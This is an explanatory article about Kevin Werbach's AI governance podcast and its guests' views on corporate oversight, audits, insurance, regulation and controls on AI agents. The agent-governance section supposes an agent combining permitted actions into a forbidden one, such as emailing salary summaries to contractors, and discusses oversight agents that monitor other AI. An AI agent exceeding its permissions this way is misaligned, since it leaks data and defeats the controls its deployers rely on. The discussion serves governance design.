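# The Road to Accountable AI, Kevin Werbach's podcast on AI governance

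## How the podcast began and how it works

*The Road to Accountable AI* is an interview podcast about how companies and governments can hold AI systems to legal and ethical standards. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, hosts the podcast, which he launched on 18 April 2024. By early June 2026 he had released 69 episodes over five seasons. Most are conversations of about half an hour with a single guest, such as an executive who runs a company's AI oversight, a government official, an academic, or the founder of a start-up that sells AI oversight tools.

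Werbach aims the show mainly at people in business. In his description of *The Road to Accountable AI*, he offers to guide listeners through the hype and to interview "the experts and executives building accountable AI systems in the real world". In February 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, that the show was "an educational journey" through the state of the art and the questions people should be asking about it.

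Werbach worked on internet policy before he turned to AI. In the 1990s he was Counsel for New Technology Policy at the US Federal Communications Commission, where he wrote a paper on the subject. He told Knowledge at Wharton that fewer than 50 million people were online at the time, and that most of them dialled in to America Online. He joined Wharton in 2004, and since 2016 he has taught a course on the law and ethics of AI, which he says was among the first at any business school.

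Werbach concludes from this history that the time to work on a technology's legal problems is when its effects are still uncertain but people can already see that they may be large. His example of a missed opportunity is Facebook. He said in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?* that nobody could reasonably have foreseen its influence in 2005, but that the influence later started to become evident "and we didn't move fast enough". He began the podcast about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, when generative AI had moved the subject from specialist circles into general politics.

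### What Werbach means by "accountable AI"

The show's title is Werbach's own term, which he arrived at through teaching. He asks the MBA students in his required course on responsibility in business to define "responsibility", and the discussion always leads to accountability. In *What is Accountable AI?*, an early post in his newsletter, Werbach defines accountability as the feeling, and the reality, that you have obligations to others, that someone can evaluate whether you have met them, and that failure may have consequences. Those consequences need not be legal; a bad conscience, a supervisor's correction or a breach of the firm's own rules also counts. Without accountability, he argues, responsibility becomes either a set of principles with no force or mere compliance, which is too rigid for real situations. He also likes the word's similarity to "accounting", which suggests measurement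 and standards.

Accountable AI is the work of understanding the legal and ethical risks of AI and organising to deal with them. An example Werbach gave in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI tools come with risks. This Wharton professor is teaching 'accountable AI.'* (2024) shows what that organising requires. An AI system recommends hiring one applicant over another, and the rejected applicant challenges the decision. The company can't justify it by saying "The AI told me to." A statement about fairness doesn't make the company accountable in Werbach's sense unless somebody there knew that checking the system was their job and the company had a procedure for finding and correcting the error.

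The podcast uses two related terms throughout. Responsible AI is the corporate practice, often assigned to a named team, of keeping a firm's AI fair, safe and lawful. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or a state controls how people build and use AI. Werbach treats both as part of accountable AI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the phrase "responsible AI" does not necessarily get an organisation to set up structures that make particular people answerable. He considers "AI ethics" even riskier because it tempts companies to stop at principles. In the newsletter post, he adds that practitioners fall into two groups. Those who work on existing problems speak of responsible AI or AI governance, while those who fear what later systems may do speak of AI safety. The European Union chose the term "trustworthy AI" instead.

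The difference is more in emphasis than in subject, and Werbach partly concedes this. He writes that a company can call itself accountable with no real commitment, just as it can call itself ethical. His guests' employers have not adopted his term either. Ray Eitel-Porter, who opened the fifth season, had been Accenture's Global Lead for Responsible AI, and Oliver Patel, a guest in November 2025, was Head of Enterprise AI Governance at the drug company AstraZeneca. The term is useful to listeners as a sign of what Werbach will press his guests on. He calls accountability "the bridge between why and how", and he is mostly interested in the how.

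Werbach's confidence about how to make AI accountable has varied. In the newsletter post, he wrote that the problems were fairly well mapped and that technical and practical tools existed to address most of them. In February 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton that everyone knew about bias, privacy, manipulation and other problems, "and yet we don't have good solutions". The later statement fits better with his reasons for founding a research lab and with how often he asks companies on the podcast what they do.

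The term "accountable AI" also carries a view about AI itself. In a November 2025 webinar announcement, the Wharton School (2025) described accountable AI as aimed at speeding up effective use of the technology by building trust, not at slowing or stopping its development. This definition rules out in advance the view that companies should pause the development of advanced AI. Werbach still does not think companies can be left to regulate themselves, and he explained why in August 2026 in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (2026). He also objects to the common description of AI as a lawless field. He gives the example of Rite Aid, the US drugstore chain, which used facial recognition badly to catch shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned it from using the technology for five years.

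Werbach made the business case in the first episode, *Why You Should Care About AI Accountability*, which he recorded without a guest. According to the episode notes, he gave five reasons for companies to take the subject seriously. He also said that 18% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index had named AI as a risk factor in their 2023 annual reports, a figure he thought "probably should have been higher."

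In October 2025, the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks in their 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed US companies file with the securities regulator (CFO Brew, *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks*, 2025). *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), put the share two years earlier at 12%. Werbach's figure is 18%, probably because the two counts used different criteria for what counts as naming a risk. The rise is steep on either figure. It is weaker evidence about conduct, since a company can list a risk without doing anything about it, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to see the disclosures as only legal caution. The most common worry was the company's own reputation, which 38% mentioned.

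### Why a podcast

Just before the launch, Werbach explained why he was starting the podcast. When he first studied the legal and ethical questions around algorithmic decisions, nearly a decade earlier, the field was small, and almost everyone in it was a researcher or policy specialist. Companies were making mistakes with AI, but few outside the big technology platforms employed anyone to prevent them. Examples of AI done right were much harder to find than examples of AI gone wrong.

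By 2024 thousands of scholars were attending the main conferences, dozens of prominent organisations were working on regulation and safety, and a growing number of well-known companies had senior executives in charge of responsible AI. Yet some of the experts Werbach most respected told him that their community was small and that they talked to the same people. Werbach, however, kept meeting able people he had not known about, and he concluded that there were several communities that seldom spoke to one another, even when they would have benefited. A weekly interview was a way to share ideas between them.

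His other reason was that you have to listen to the people building solutions to learn what is really going on, even with so many glossy reports from consulting firms, detailed white papers from policy organisations and lofty principles available. What companies tell him lends this some support. He told The Philadelphia Citizen that executives keep saying they do not know what everyone else is doing or what the best practices are. Even the large technology companies, which have invested most, still ask which kinds of governance are effective, based on the data.

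If much of the practice of AI governance is unpublished, interviews are an easy way to learn about it. They are less suited to verifying it, because guests often run the programmes they describe and half an hour leaves little time to establish whether a programme works.

### Format and seasons

Four episodes came out on launch day, including Werbach's solo introduction. Nearly every episode since then has had one guest. According to the directory Play Podcasts, Werbach's *The Road to Accountable AI* (2024) has about 40 hours of audio in total, and most episodes run between 33 and 37 minutes, with a median of 35. The outliers are not far from this range. My Podcast Data's *The Road to Accountable AI* lists the episode with Kay Firth-Butterfield, formerly head of AI at the World Economic Forum, at 29 and a half minutes, and WhichPodcast's *The Road to Accountable AI* lists the one with the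 AI policy researcher Helen Toner at 41.

Each episode comes with notes that include a paragraph or two of summary, a biography of the guest, and links to the guest's writing or to press coverage. Later seasons usually have transcripts too, though the December 2025 notes for the investor Mitch Kapor don't link to one. The summaries are the show's paraphrases, and some were published in haste. The notes for Brad Carson, a former congressman who now runs an advocacy group, contain a sentence that mentions immediate AI harms "like" and then skips to catastrophic risks, leaving out the example. The transcript, where there is one, is a better source for a guest's exact views.

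Guests often refer to a few legal and technical texts. The EU AI Act is a law that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds rules for general-purpose models. According to the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in 2026 to delay several deadlines for high-risk systems. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US government's standards agency on finding, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Walter Haydock, whose firm StackAware helps companies manage AI risk, sorts these texts by how a company can show that it follows them. According to Werbach's episode notes, Haydock argues that a company either complies with a law or does not, can vouch for itself under a voluntary framework such as NIST's, and can have an outsider certify it against ISO/IEC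 42001.

New episodes come out weekly on Thursdays during a season. The fourth season skipped 30 October and Thanksgiving, but the fifth did not miss a week. Breaks between seasons last two months or more, and the schedule roughly follows the academic year.

| Season | Dates | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April to July 2024 | 16 |
| 2 | September to December 2024 | 12 |
| 3 | April to June 2025 | 13 |
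| 4 | September to 18 December 2025 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 March to 4 June 2026 | 13 |

The table runs to 10 June 2026, the date of the Play Podcasts listing. The last episode listed is a 4 June conversation with Venkat Siva, of the company Compfly, about governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Some directories give higher totals because they count items that are not episodes, such as the trailer and a summer 2024 notice, "See you in September for Season 2!", which WhichPodcast lists among the episodes. Play Podcasts has 70 entries, although the seasons add up to 69. In October 2025, when Werbach had released 47 episodes, Castbox showed 48 and Rephonic showed 49. Play Podcasts also describes the show as fortnightly, which matches the average frequency of its weekly schedule when breaks are included.

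### The show's ties to Wharton

Werbach publishes the podcast under his own name. When Wharton gathered its podcasts into a network in 2025, Wharton Executive Education's *Faculty Insights, On Demand* (2025) listed five shows, but not *The Road to Accountable AI*. The only one about AI was *Where AI Works*, which Wharton makes with the consulting firm Accenture. Werbach's podcast is part of a group of projects he has built at the school around the same idea.

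The largest is the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, which opened in January 2025, nine months after the podcast began. Werbach leads it with Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar who helped set up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its researchers study how organisations govern AI, how states regulate it, and what moral questions it raises, including whether an AI system could count as a person. The lab co-hosted a meeting at Peking University in May 2025 and held its first research conference in February 2026. It has also started the *Wharton Accountable AI Forum*, a series of short essays based on academic research.

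The lab's research plan resembles the podcast's premise. Werbach told Knowledge at Wharton that the lab would first find out what organisations do, what succeeds and where the gaps are. It would not give companies a list of best practices, because a firm that develops models, a large enterprise that buys them and a small start-up face different problems. He planned to use surveys and interviews, which can reach many more firms than a weekly show. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist listed among the lab's affiliated faculty, discussed military AI on the podcast in March 2026. The lab also promotes the show on its website, where it invites companies and AI developers to become partners.

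Werbach's Substack newsletter, also called *The Road to Accountable AI*, predates the podcast. He used it to define "accountable AI", to announce the show and, in August 2024, to publish two long posts on SB 1047, a fiercely contested California bill on AI safety. His own most recent post appeared on 13 November 2024, a week after the US presidential election. The later entries come from another newsletter, PCB Central, and belong to a series on what AI regulators could learn from bank supervision. Werbach co-wrote part of that series. The podcast has thus become his main regular outlet on the subject.

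The enterprise also includes a paid executive course. Wharton School's *Wharton Executive Education Brings Managers a Roadmap for Effective AI Oversight* (2024) announced the course on 25 April 2024, one week after the podcast's launch. The course first ran from October to December that year. In 2026 it cost $8,000 for nine weeks, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Strategies for Accountable AI*. Participants attend a 90-minute live session online most weeks, work through recorded material in between, and finish by writing an impact assessment of an AI system of their choice.

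They also watch interviews with six outside experts, recorded for the course. Five of the six were guests in the podcast's first season, including Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce and Navrina Singh, whose firm Credo AI sells AI governance software. The free show and the $8,000 course draw on many of the same people, and the school has a commercial interest in executives believing they need those people's expertise.

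## Guests on how companies should govern AI

The guests who run AI governance inside companies, or sell it to them, assume that a company needs more than a set of principles. They disagree on practical questions, such as whether to spread the work through the whole business or build a stronger specialist team, and what evidence should satisfy an outsider. At least one guest thinks the usual advice suits only large enterprises.

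### Who should do the work

In the episode of 12 March 2026, Ray Eitel-Porter, who used to lead Accenture's work on responsible AI, argued for spreading responsibility widely. According to Werbach's episode notes, he argued that companies get the benefits of AI only if they build responsibility into ordinary business processes and stop treating it as a separate compliance exercise. This means checkpoints in the workflow, technical limits on what a system can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

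Eitel-Porter would also match scrutiny to the possible harm. The company asks each team what it intends an AI system to do, which people with no technical training can answer. Teams also have less reason to play down the danger than if they were asked to rate their own project's risk.

Ravit Dotan, a philosopher who runs the consulting firm TechBetter, reached a similar conclusion on 6 November 2025 by looking at why programmes fail. In Werbach's summary, she argues that companies often know what they should do, but their structure and incentives make it hard to do. They put AI ethics in a separate team with little power or money, and they give engineers reasons not to raise concerns. Governance frameworks list the systems a company should have but don't help with the internal politics of getting them adopted. Dotan now spends more of her time teaching people to use AI thoughtfully. She wants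 them to stop asking it for finished work, which erodes their skills and makes them less critical of the results.

Trey Causey had run one of these separate teams, as Head of Responsible AI at the job site Indeed. He appeared on 30 October 2025, a week before Dotan, and was also critical of how such teams work now. According to Werbach's notes, he said that their aims conflict with the business's, that people see their failures but not the harm they prevent, and that companies have given them a mandate too broad for any team to fulfil. Causey thinks these teams need technical skill, because engineers respect a team that can build solutions itself and may ignore one that only writes policy.

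He described how his team at Indeed measured bias. The team replaced rules of thumb with a scientific definition and brought in the legal and product teams before any analysis began. Involving them early matters because colleagues who have already accepted a measure will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

Dotan and Causey agree that the typical responsible AI team is weak, but disagree about whether expertise would make it strong. Causey's evidence comes from employment, a heavily regulated field where companies already have legal reasons to listen to such a team. In other fields, a company could still overrule a skilled team to meet a launch date. Dotan's remedy of teaching employees better habits does not change the incentives she blames. Spreading responsibility could also undermine accountability as Werbach defines it, because if checking an AI system is part of everyone's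 job, nobody in particular may have to answer for it.

Mastercard's programme combines the two approaches. Caroline Louveaux, the company's Chief Privacy, AI and Data Responsibility Officer, described it on 23 October 2025. Werbach's notes give the main steps:

1. Mastercard adopted a set of Data and Technology Responsibility Principles and began building its programme long before the current AI boom.
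2. It already practised privacy by design, which means dealing with privacy while a product is still on the drawing board. It extended this practice into a single global framework for AI, in line with the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.
3. It automated the assessments of low-risk uses, which leaves staff more time for difficult ones.
4. It set up an AI Governance Council, through which executives keep oversight.

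A product team at Mastercard encounters the rules in its normal work, while a named officer and a council are accountable for them. The company started ahead because it already had privacy reviews. Louveaux is describing her own programme, and the number of projects the council has refused would be better evidence of its power than its place on an organisation chart.

The automated step may become the most important one, because no central team can read every proposal in a company where everyone can use AI and build with it. Oliver Patel of AstraZeneca told Werbach on 13 November 2025 that governing AI under those conditions is the biggest hurdle ahead, according to Werbach's notes.

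### What counts as proof

Walter Haydock of StackAware, who appeared on 9 April 2026, puts more weight on outside certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001, than on a company's own claims. According to Werbach's notes, Haydock would assign a dollar value to each potential failure. He wants companies to stop rating risks by colour and then doing calculations with those ratings.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a chatbot error that would cost it $2 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year. A control that halves the risk saves $50,000 a year, so it is worth buying at $30,000. A red or amber risk label wouldn't be enough to work that out. But for most AI failures the probability is a guess, which makes the calculation less reliable.

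Haydock's own firm, StackAware, has gone through the ISO process. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) says that to comply, StackAware had to assess the risks and impacts of its AI and decide how to treat the risks it found. An auditor can check that a company has done this. Shea Brown, chief executive of the auditing firm BABL AI, explained the limits of such a check in BABL AI's *ISO 42001*, saying the standard "is about showing your work", meaning structured processes, documentation and accountability. A company could have all of these and still use a hiring tool that treats women worse than men. Somebody has to test the tool's results to find out.

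New York City requires such a test under Local Law 144. Employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells these audits. Brown, a former astrophysicist, discussed the role of audits on the podcast in October 2024. BABL AI promoted the episode in Werner (2024), *BABL AI CEO Shea Brown Featured on “The Road to Accountable AI”*.

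The law has worked badly. It took effect on 1 January 2023, but a month later the city had still not clarified several aspects of the audit, according to BABL AI's *NYC Algorithm Hiring Law* (2023). *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, reviewed the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's consumer and worker protection agency handled complaints inconsistently, did little checking on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately.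 The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law has a larger gap that better enforcement would not fix. Employers do not have to do anything when an audit finds bias, according to a data profile from the City of New York (2025). New York's experience is therefore weak evidence against audits in general but stronger evidence against audits without consequences. It bears on any proposal to rely on audits, including that of Alexandru Voica, a December 2025 guest who wants AI companies to submit to them.

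Richa Kaul, who appeared on 2 April 2026, thinks customers can hold suppliers to standards. A supplier that fails to meet one may lose the sale. Kaul founded Complyance, which makes software for managing risk and compliance. Her examples are SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a supplier protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. In Werbach's summary, she argues that such standards often matter more in practice than government regulation, because the market demands them and companies can then manage risks before the law requires it.

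Kaul supplied an objection to her own argument when she said that many companies' AI governance committees lack the technical knowledge to question suppliers about where customer data goes, whether it trains models for other clients, and what steps reduce hallucination, the tendency of AI to make up facts. Market pressure depends on buyers asking good questions, and it works best when the buyer is the one at risk. A company will insist on the security of its own data, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool can't apply the same pressure because they aren't the toolmaker's customer.

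On 16 April 2026, Phil Dawson, Head of AI Policy and Partnerships at Armilla AI, presented insurance as another source of pressure on companies. Armilla arranges insurance for AI risks with backing from the Lloyd's market in London. It began by testing AI models. According to Werbach's notes, companies grew more worried when its reports showed them where their models underperformed, and Armilla then moved into insurance. An insurer that will have to pay for failures has a financial reason to check a company's controls and to charge more when they are poor.

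Haydock hopes that certification, insurance and legal safe harbours will reinforce one another. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it has followed a recognised standard. The company would first get an independent auditor to certify its controls. An insurer would then use the audit data to set a premium, charging less for good results. The safe harbour would give the company another reason to seek certification and reduce the claims the insurer expected to pay. Much of this would be private governance, meaning oversight by standards bodies, auditors, insurers or customers instead of the state, though the safe harbour would still need a legislature or a court. Lauren Wagner had discussed private governance on the show in April 2025.

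Insurers still lack most of what they need to price AI insurance. Haydock wants them to have machine-readable audit data, but he estimates that audits are still about 90% manual. Dawson says the main difficulty is the lack of claims data, so insurers have to rely on indirect signs that a company is well run. A certificate is an obvious sign to use, but for now the scheme would be circular. Insurers would trust the certificate because they have no record of losses, and companies would value it because insurers trust it, before anyone had shown that certified companies cause less harm. Dawson proposes that policymakers encourage disclosure and third-party assessment, so that insurers can price coverage for each system based on an evaluation of how the company governs it.

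Some companies already sell AI certification and insurance together. *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by the law firm Orrick, features a business that offers the makers of AI agents insurance and a certificate based on an audit. A company that insures what it certifies has a reason to keep its standard strict, because it may have to pay when something it certified causes a loss.

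### Whether the advice fits most firms

In his 7 May 2026 episode on AI governance in smaller organisations, Var Shankar argued that the usual guidance is written for large enterprises. A company like Mastercard has the resources for a governance council, while a small firm needs the same hours to read a framework and prepare for an audit but has far fewer people to share the work.

On 30 April, Katie Fowler discussed data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Fowler is Director of Responsible Business at the foundation, the charity of the news and information company Thomson Reuters.

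The researchers included more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and within each sector they favoured companies with high market values and many employees. They aimed to draw about 60% of the companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. They then collected annual reports, policies and web pages, and used a large language model to fill in a standard questionnaire for each company. The model could record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

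| What companies report | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| The ability to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
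| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

These figures measure disclosure, so a company that keeps a perfect register of its models but never mentions it in public counts among the 97.3% without one. Fowler (2026) concludes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that AI governance "is hard to prove in practice", which is a fair reading. The data give much weaker support to the idea that 97% of large companies don't know which models they run.

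Of the companies worth $50 billion or more, 60% report an AI strategy and 46.5% report dedicated governance resources, compared with 33% and 22% of those worth less than $2 billion. Some of this gap may reflect region rather than size, since 45% of the largest companies have their headquarters in North America and half of the smallest are in Asia. Even a company worth $1.5 billion is much larger than most businesses. The sample mostly leaves out the organisations Shankar has in mind, so the study is consistent with his argument but doesn't really test it.

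Companies may be able to start more cheaply by giving AI governance to their data protection officer. Companies that report a resource for AI governance most often name this officer, although only 11% do so. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO consider this workable for smaller teams if the company trains the officer and formally redefines the job. Mastercard began in roughly this way, with privacy staff and privacy reviews.

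The figures also bear on the argument between Dotan and Causey. Companies report oversight most often at the top, and much less often in the places where Eitel-Porter would look for it, such as human-oversight policies and model registers. This fits Dotan's view that companies know what to do but fail to do it, although annual reports are worst at describing everyday practice. Causey's overstretched specialists may not be typical, because more than two-thirds of the companies report no governance team or resource at all.

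The results offer little to anyone hoping to rely on outside proof. Only 9% of the companies say they have controls against bias, and only 2% of those, about five companies in the whole sample, mention a third-party audit. Among the 13% that follow an AI framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, 12% the NIST framework and 10% an ISO/IEC standard for AI. Nearly half of the companies citing the EU law operate outside the EU, which supports Eitel-Porter's remark that many multinationals treat it as a global baseline. Binding law seems to have more influence on these companies than Haydock's certifiable standards. The results don't contradict Kaul's claim about the market, because her examples are security standards and the researchers asked about AI frameworks.

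### Governing AI agents

Most of this advice assumes that an AI system produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it, but AI agents take the action themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to them, which is the economic study of delegating work to someone you cannot fully supervise.

Under Kaul's method, a company maps every action an agent can take, works out where the risk is greatest, identifies the critical decisions, and requires a human to sign off on each one, according to Werbach's notes. An agent that handles refunds, for example, might look up orders freely but need a person's approval for any payment above $500. The method is easy to explain to a board, but it depends on human attention. A reviewer who faces 400 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

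Venkat Siva of Compfly argued on 4 June 2026 for placing controls at the execution boundary, the point where an agent's decision becomes an action. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) describes such a design, using the example of an agent that helps an insurer assess a commercial property. The agent can read documents and consult a knowledge base, but it cannot change anything itself. To change something, it submits a structured proposal, and separate software checks the proposal against fixed rules before carrying it out or refusing. The same proposal always gets the same result under these rules, but might not if a language model were checking it.

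The two approaches work well together. Kaul's map shows which actions need control, and a gate at the point of execution stops the agent from skipping the approval. The gate can also hold a large payment until a person has reviewed it. How many decisions people should make themselves remains in dispute. Fixed rules can handle thousands of actions an hour, but they catch only the problems that someone anticipated.

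Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* raises a problem for both. Because agents reason as they go, a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. An agent allowed to read a salary file, write summaries and email contractors could email a contractor a summary of the salaries. Checking each action separately would miss this. Agents bought from other companies are harder still to govern, because the buyer doesn't control their code or instructions and so can't be sure that Kaul's map is complete. A gate in the buyer's own systems works better here, because it can block an action without knowing how the agent chose it.

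Heather Domin, who heads responsible AI at the technology services company HCLTech, raised another possibility on 2 October 2025, "oversight agents", which Werbach's notes describe as using AI to govern AI. Such an agent could in principle monitor a whole sequence of actions and detect what it was leading to. The company would then have to decide who checks the agent, and whether that person has the technical skill Causey asks for.

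## Guests on regulation, liability and self-regulation

A company that buys an AI agent can limit what the agent does in its own systems but has little say over how the developer built the underlying model. Several of Werbach's guests have discussed who should hold those developers to account. Dragos Tudorache, who helped write the EU AI Act, favors legislation, while Adam Thierer worries more about the burdens laws impose. Dean Ball expects the courts to play a large part whatever legislators do. Lauren Wagner prefers private governance, and Mitch Kapor doubts that the largest AI companies will restrain themselves.

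### Statutes, lawsuits and markets

Tudorache was a Romanian member of the European Parliament and one of the AI Act's two principal negotiators. He appeared on 2 May 2024, three months before the law came into force. According to Werbach's summary, they discussed an urgent need for regulation and international coordination. The Act concentrates on high-risk uses of AI and fills gaps in earlier EU laws, including the GDPR, which protects personal data, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. For example, the GDPR limits what a hiring tool may do with an applicant's data, and the AI Act adds duties for the tool's developer, such as managing its risks and documenting how it works.

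The Act uses technology-neutral language and includes mechanisms for adapting the law so that it doesn't quickly become outdated as AI changes, but legislators still had to add provisions on generative AI in a hurry. Tudorache and Werbach also discussed enforcement, where they saw difficulties like those of the GDPR, and whether the EU might need further laws.

Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and appeared in September 2025, after leaving the White House. According to Werbach's notes, he argued that the EU AI Act puts impossible compliance burdens on older software and failed to anticipate generative AI. The second criticism is fair of the European Commission's 2021 proposal but less so of the final law, to which legislators had added rules for general-purpose models. Ball also considers the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights symbolic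 and wasteful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint at the White House, had described its five principles to Werbach in July 2024.

Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He was a guest on 3 October 2024, a few days after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. In another interview, listed in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy and Innovation*, he ranked the bill's passage and veto among the five most important moments in digital technology policy. His first principle for regulating AI, according to the same page, is to avoid stifling it.

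He would regulate AI by sector rather than through a general law. In Werbach's notes, AI is a "field-of-fields", so a medical regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a transport regulator with self-driving cars. Thierer and Werbach also discussed how to protect smaller developers, for whom fixed compliance costs matter most. A $200,000 audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but equals a tenth of revenue for a start-up with $2 million. Conflicting state laws multiply such costs. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Thierer's main complaint about a congressional task force's AI report was that it did not adequately address the growing patchwork of state rules.

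Regulation by sector works less well for developers of general-purpose models, because the same model may draft a doctor's notes and write banking software. The health regulator can set conditions for the hospital and the financial regulator for the bank, but neither is clearly responsible for the model itself.

According to the notes, Ball told Werbach that tort liability, which lets people sue whoever harmed them, is an inevitable and underappreciated force in AI governance. He predicted that it will challenge companies as AI systems move from giving information to acting for their users. A chatbot's user normally decides whether to follow its advice, so the developer can blame that decision when things go wrong. The developer loses much of that defence if an AI agent sends a payment itself. Courts can also hear such cases before a legislature passes an AI law.

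Ball expects this more than he welcomes it. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), he argued that innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to tort suits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. The pattern is real, but two of the examples support a different conclusion. US regulators authorise vaccines and license rocket launches, so those companies got protection from lawsuits along with government approval beforehand, an arrangement Thierer would be unlikely to accept for AI.

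Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, treats lawsuits as one of three ways to deal with harm by AI agents. Suppose an agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. The stick is ordinary tort law, under which the customer sues and has to establish who was legally responsible. The carrot is immunity for developers that have accepted third-party audits and published the required disclosures. The net is a compensation scheme that pays the customer quickly without deciding who was at fault. The carrot resembles the safe harbour that Walter Haydock wants to combine with certification and insurance, but the customer may lose the right to sue because the developer passed an audit. The net would still compensate the customer, but it gives the developer little reason to be careful unless the developer's contributions to the scheme rise with the harm its agents do.

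Wagner, who has worked at Google and Meta, made the case for private governance on 17 April 2025. According to Werbach's notes, she would guide developers with market incentives and greater transparency rather than heavy-handed regulation. Her tools include fuller model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. She sees drawbacks in SB 1047 but praised the debate about the bill for including so many people.

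Government still has a role as a customer in Wagner's scheme. If a large public agency bought only models with detailed cards, developers that wanted the contract would write them, and everybody else could read them. This is quicker than passing a law and avoids the patchwork Thierer describes. But it affects only developers that want to sell to the government, and a procurement office can drop the requirement as easily as it adopted it.

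Kapor founded the software company Lotus in the 1980s and later co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He appeared on the show on 4 December 2025. In Werbach's summary, Kapor argues that self-regulation by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will probably fail because their incentives to gather power and wealth are too strong, and that they need outside pressure and oversight. He also thinks technologists overestimate how far technology can solve human problems, and he sees AI as a chance to avoid the mistakes people made with social media. Werbach draws much the same lesson from Facebook.

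Kapor's argument does not refute Wagner's, because an outside auditor or insurer is not the company itself. It does apply to any auditor that the developer chooses and pays, since the auditor wants to be hired again. Kapor himself also works through private organizations. His venture firm backs start-ups that narrow gaps in access or opportunity, and he helps steer Humanity AI, a $500 million philanthropic initiative. He believes targeted projects can make a difference without matching the big AI labs' spending, though it is hard to see how such projects would change the labs' incentives.

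### Rules on design or on outcomes

Brad Carson and Alexandru Voica both want outside checks on AI companies, but they disagree about what the law should cover. Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published Haykel's report. In the summary of his episode, *Brad Carson* (2025), he calls for regulating the design of models as well as their deployment. Voica, Head of Corporate Affairs and Policy at the AI video company Synthesia, argued nearly the opposite on 18 December 2025. According to Werbach's notes, he criticised the EU AI Act for regulating how companies build AI systems when it should focus on harmful outcomes. He prefers the British approach, citing the law that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography a crime.

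Voica's best evidence is that smaller models can now match frontier capabilities while staying below regulatory thresholds for computing power. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer with better methods could train a model with the same abilities on a tenth of the computing power and avoid the extra duties. This is a strong objection to using computing power as the test, but a weaker one to design rules in general, because a regulator could measure what a model can do instead.

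Outcome rules can also fall short. The deepfake law punishes the person who makes the image, but the company whose software made it possible has no reason to change that software unless legislators also impose duties on it. Synthesia already tries to prevent harm by requiring explicit permission before it creates a digital replica of a person and by moderating every video before rendering it. Voica concedes that the company has lost some business because of these safeguards, although he considers trust essential for selling to large companies. A design rule would require less careful competitors to take the same kind of precautions.

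Voica's proposal for audits is hard to reconcile with his criticism of the Act. He wants AI companies to submit to rigorous third-party audits using ISO standards instead of writing philosophical position papers, but ISO/IEC 42001 is also about process. A standard is easier to revise than a statute, but an audit against it would still not test the product. Synthesia has better evidence from a public red-teaming exercise organised by NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which its moderation system withstood people's attempts to get harmful content past it.

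Carson doesn't reject rules on deployment, so the two men could agree on much. They differ most over irreparable harms. A penalty comes too late for those, so the law has to affect the model before its release.

Carson is also more optimistic than most guests that such rules will pass. He argues that AI, unlike electricity or the automobile, has been deeply unpopular from the start, and that this has produced a rare alliance of sceptics in both US parties. But voters who dislike AI may disagree about whether to restrict model design, data centres or job losses. Carson's own list ranges from model design to export controls on computing power and sharing the economic gains widely.

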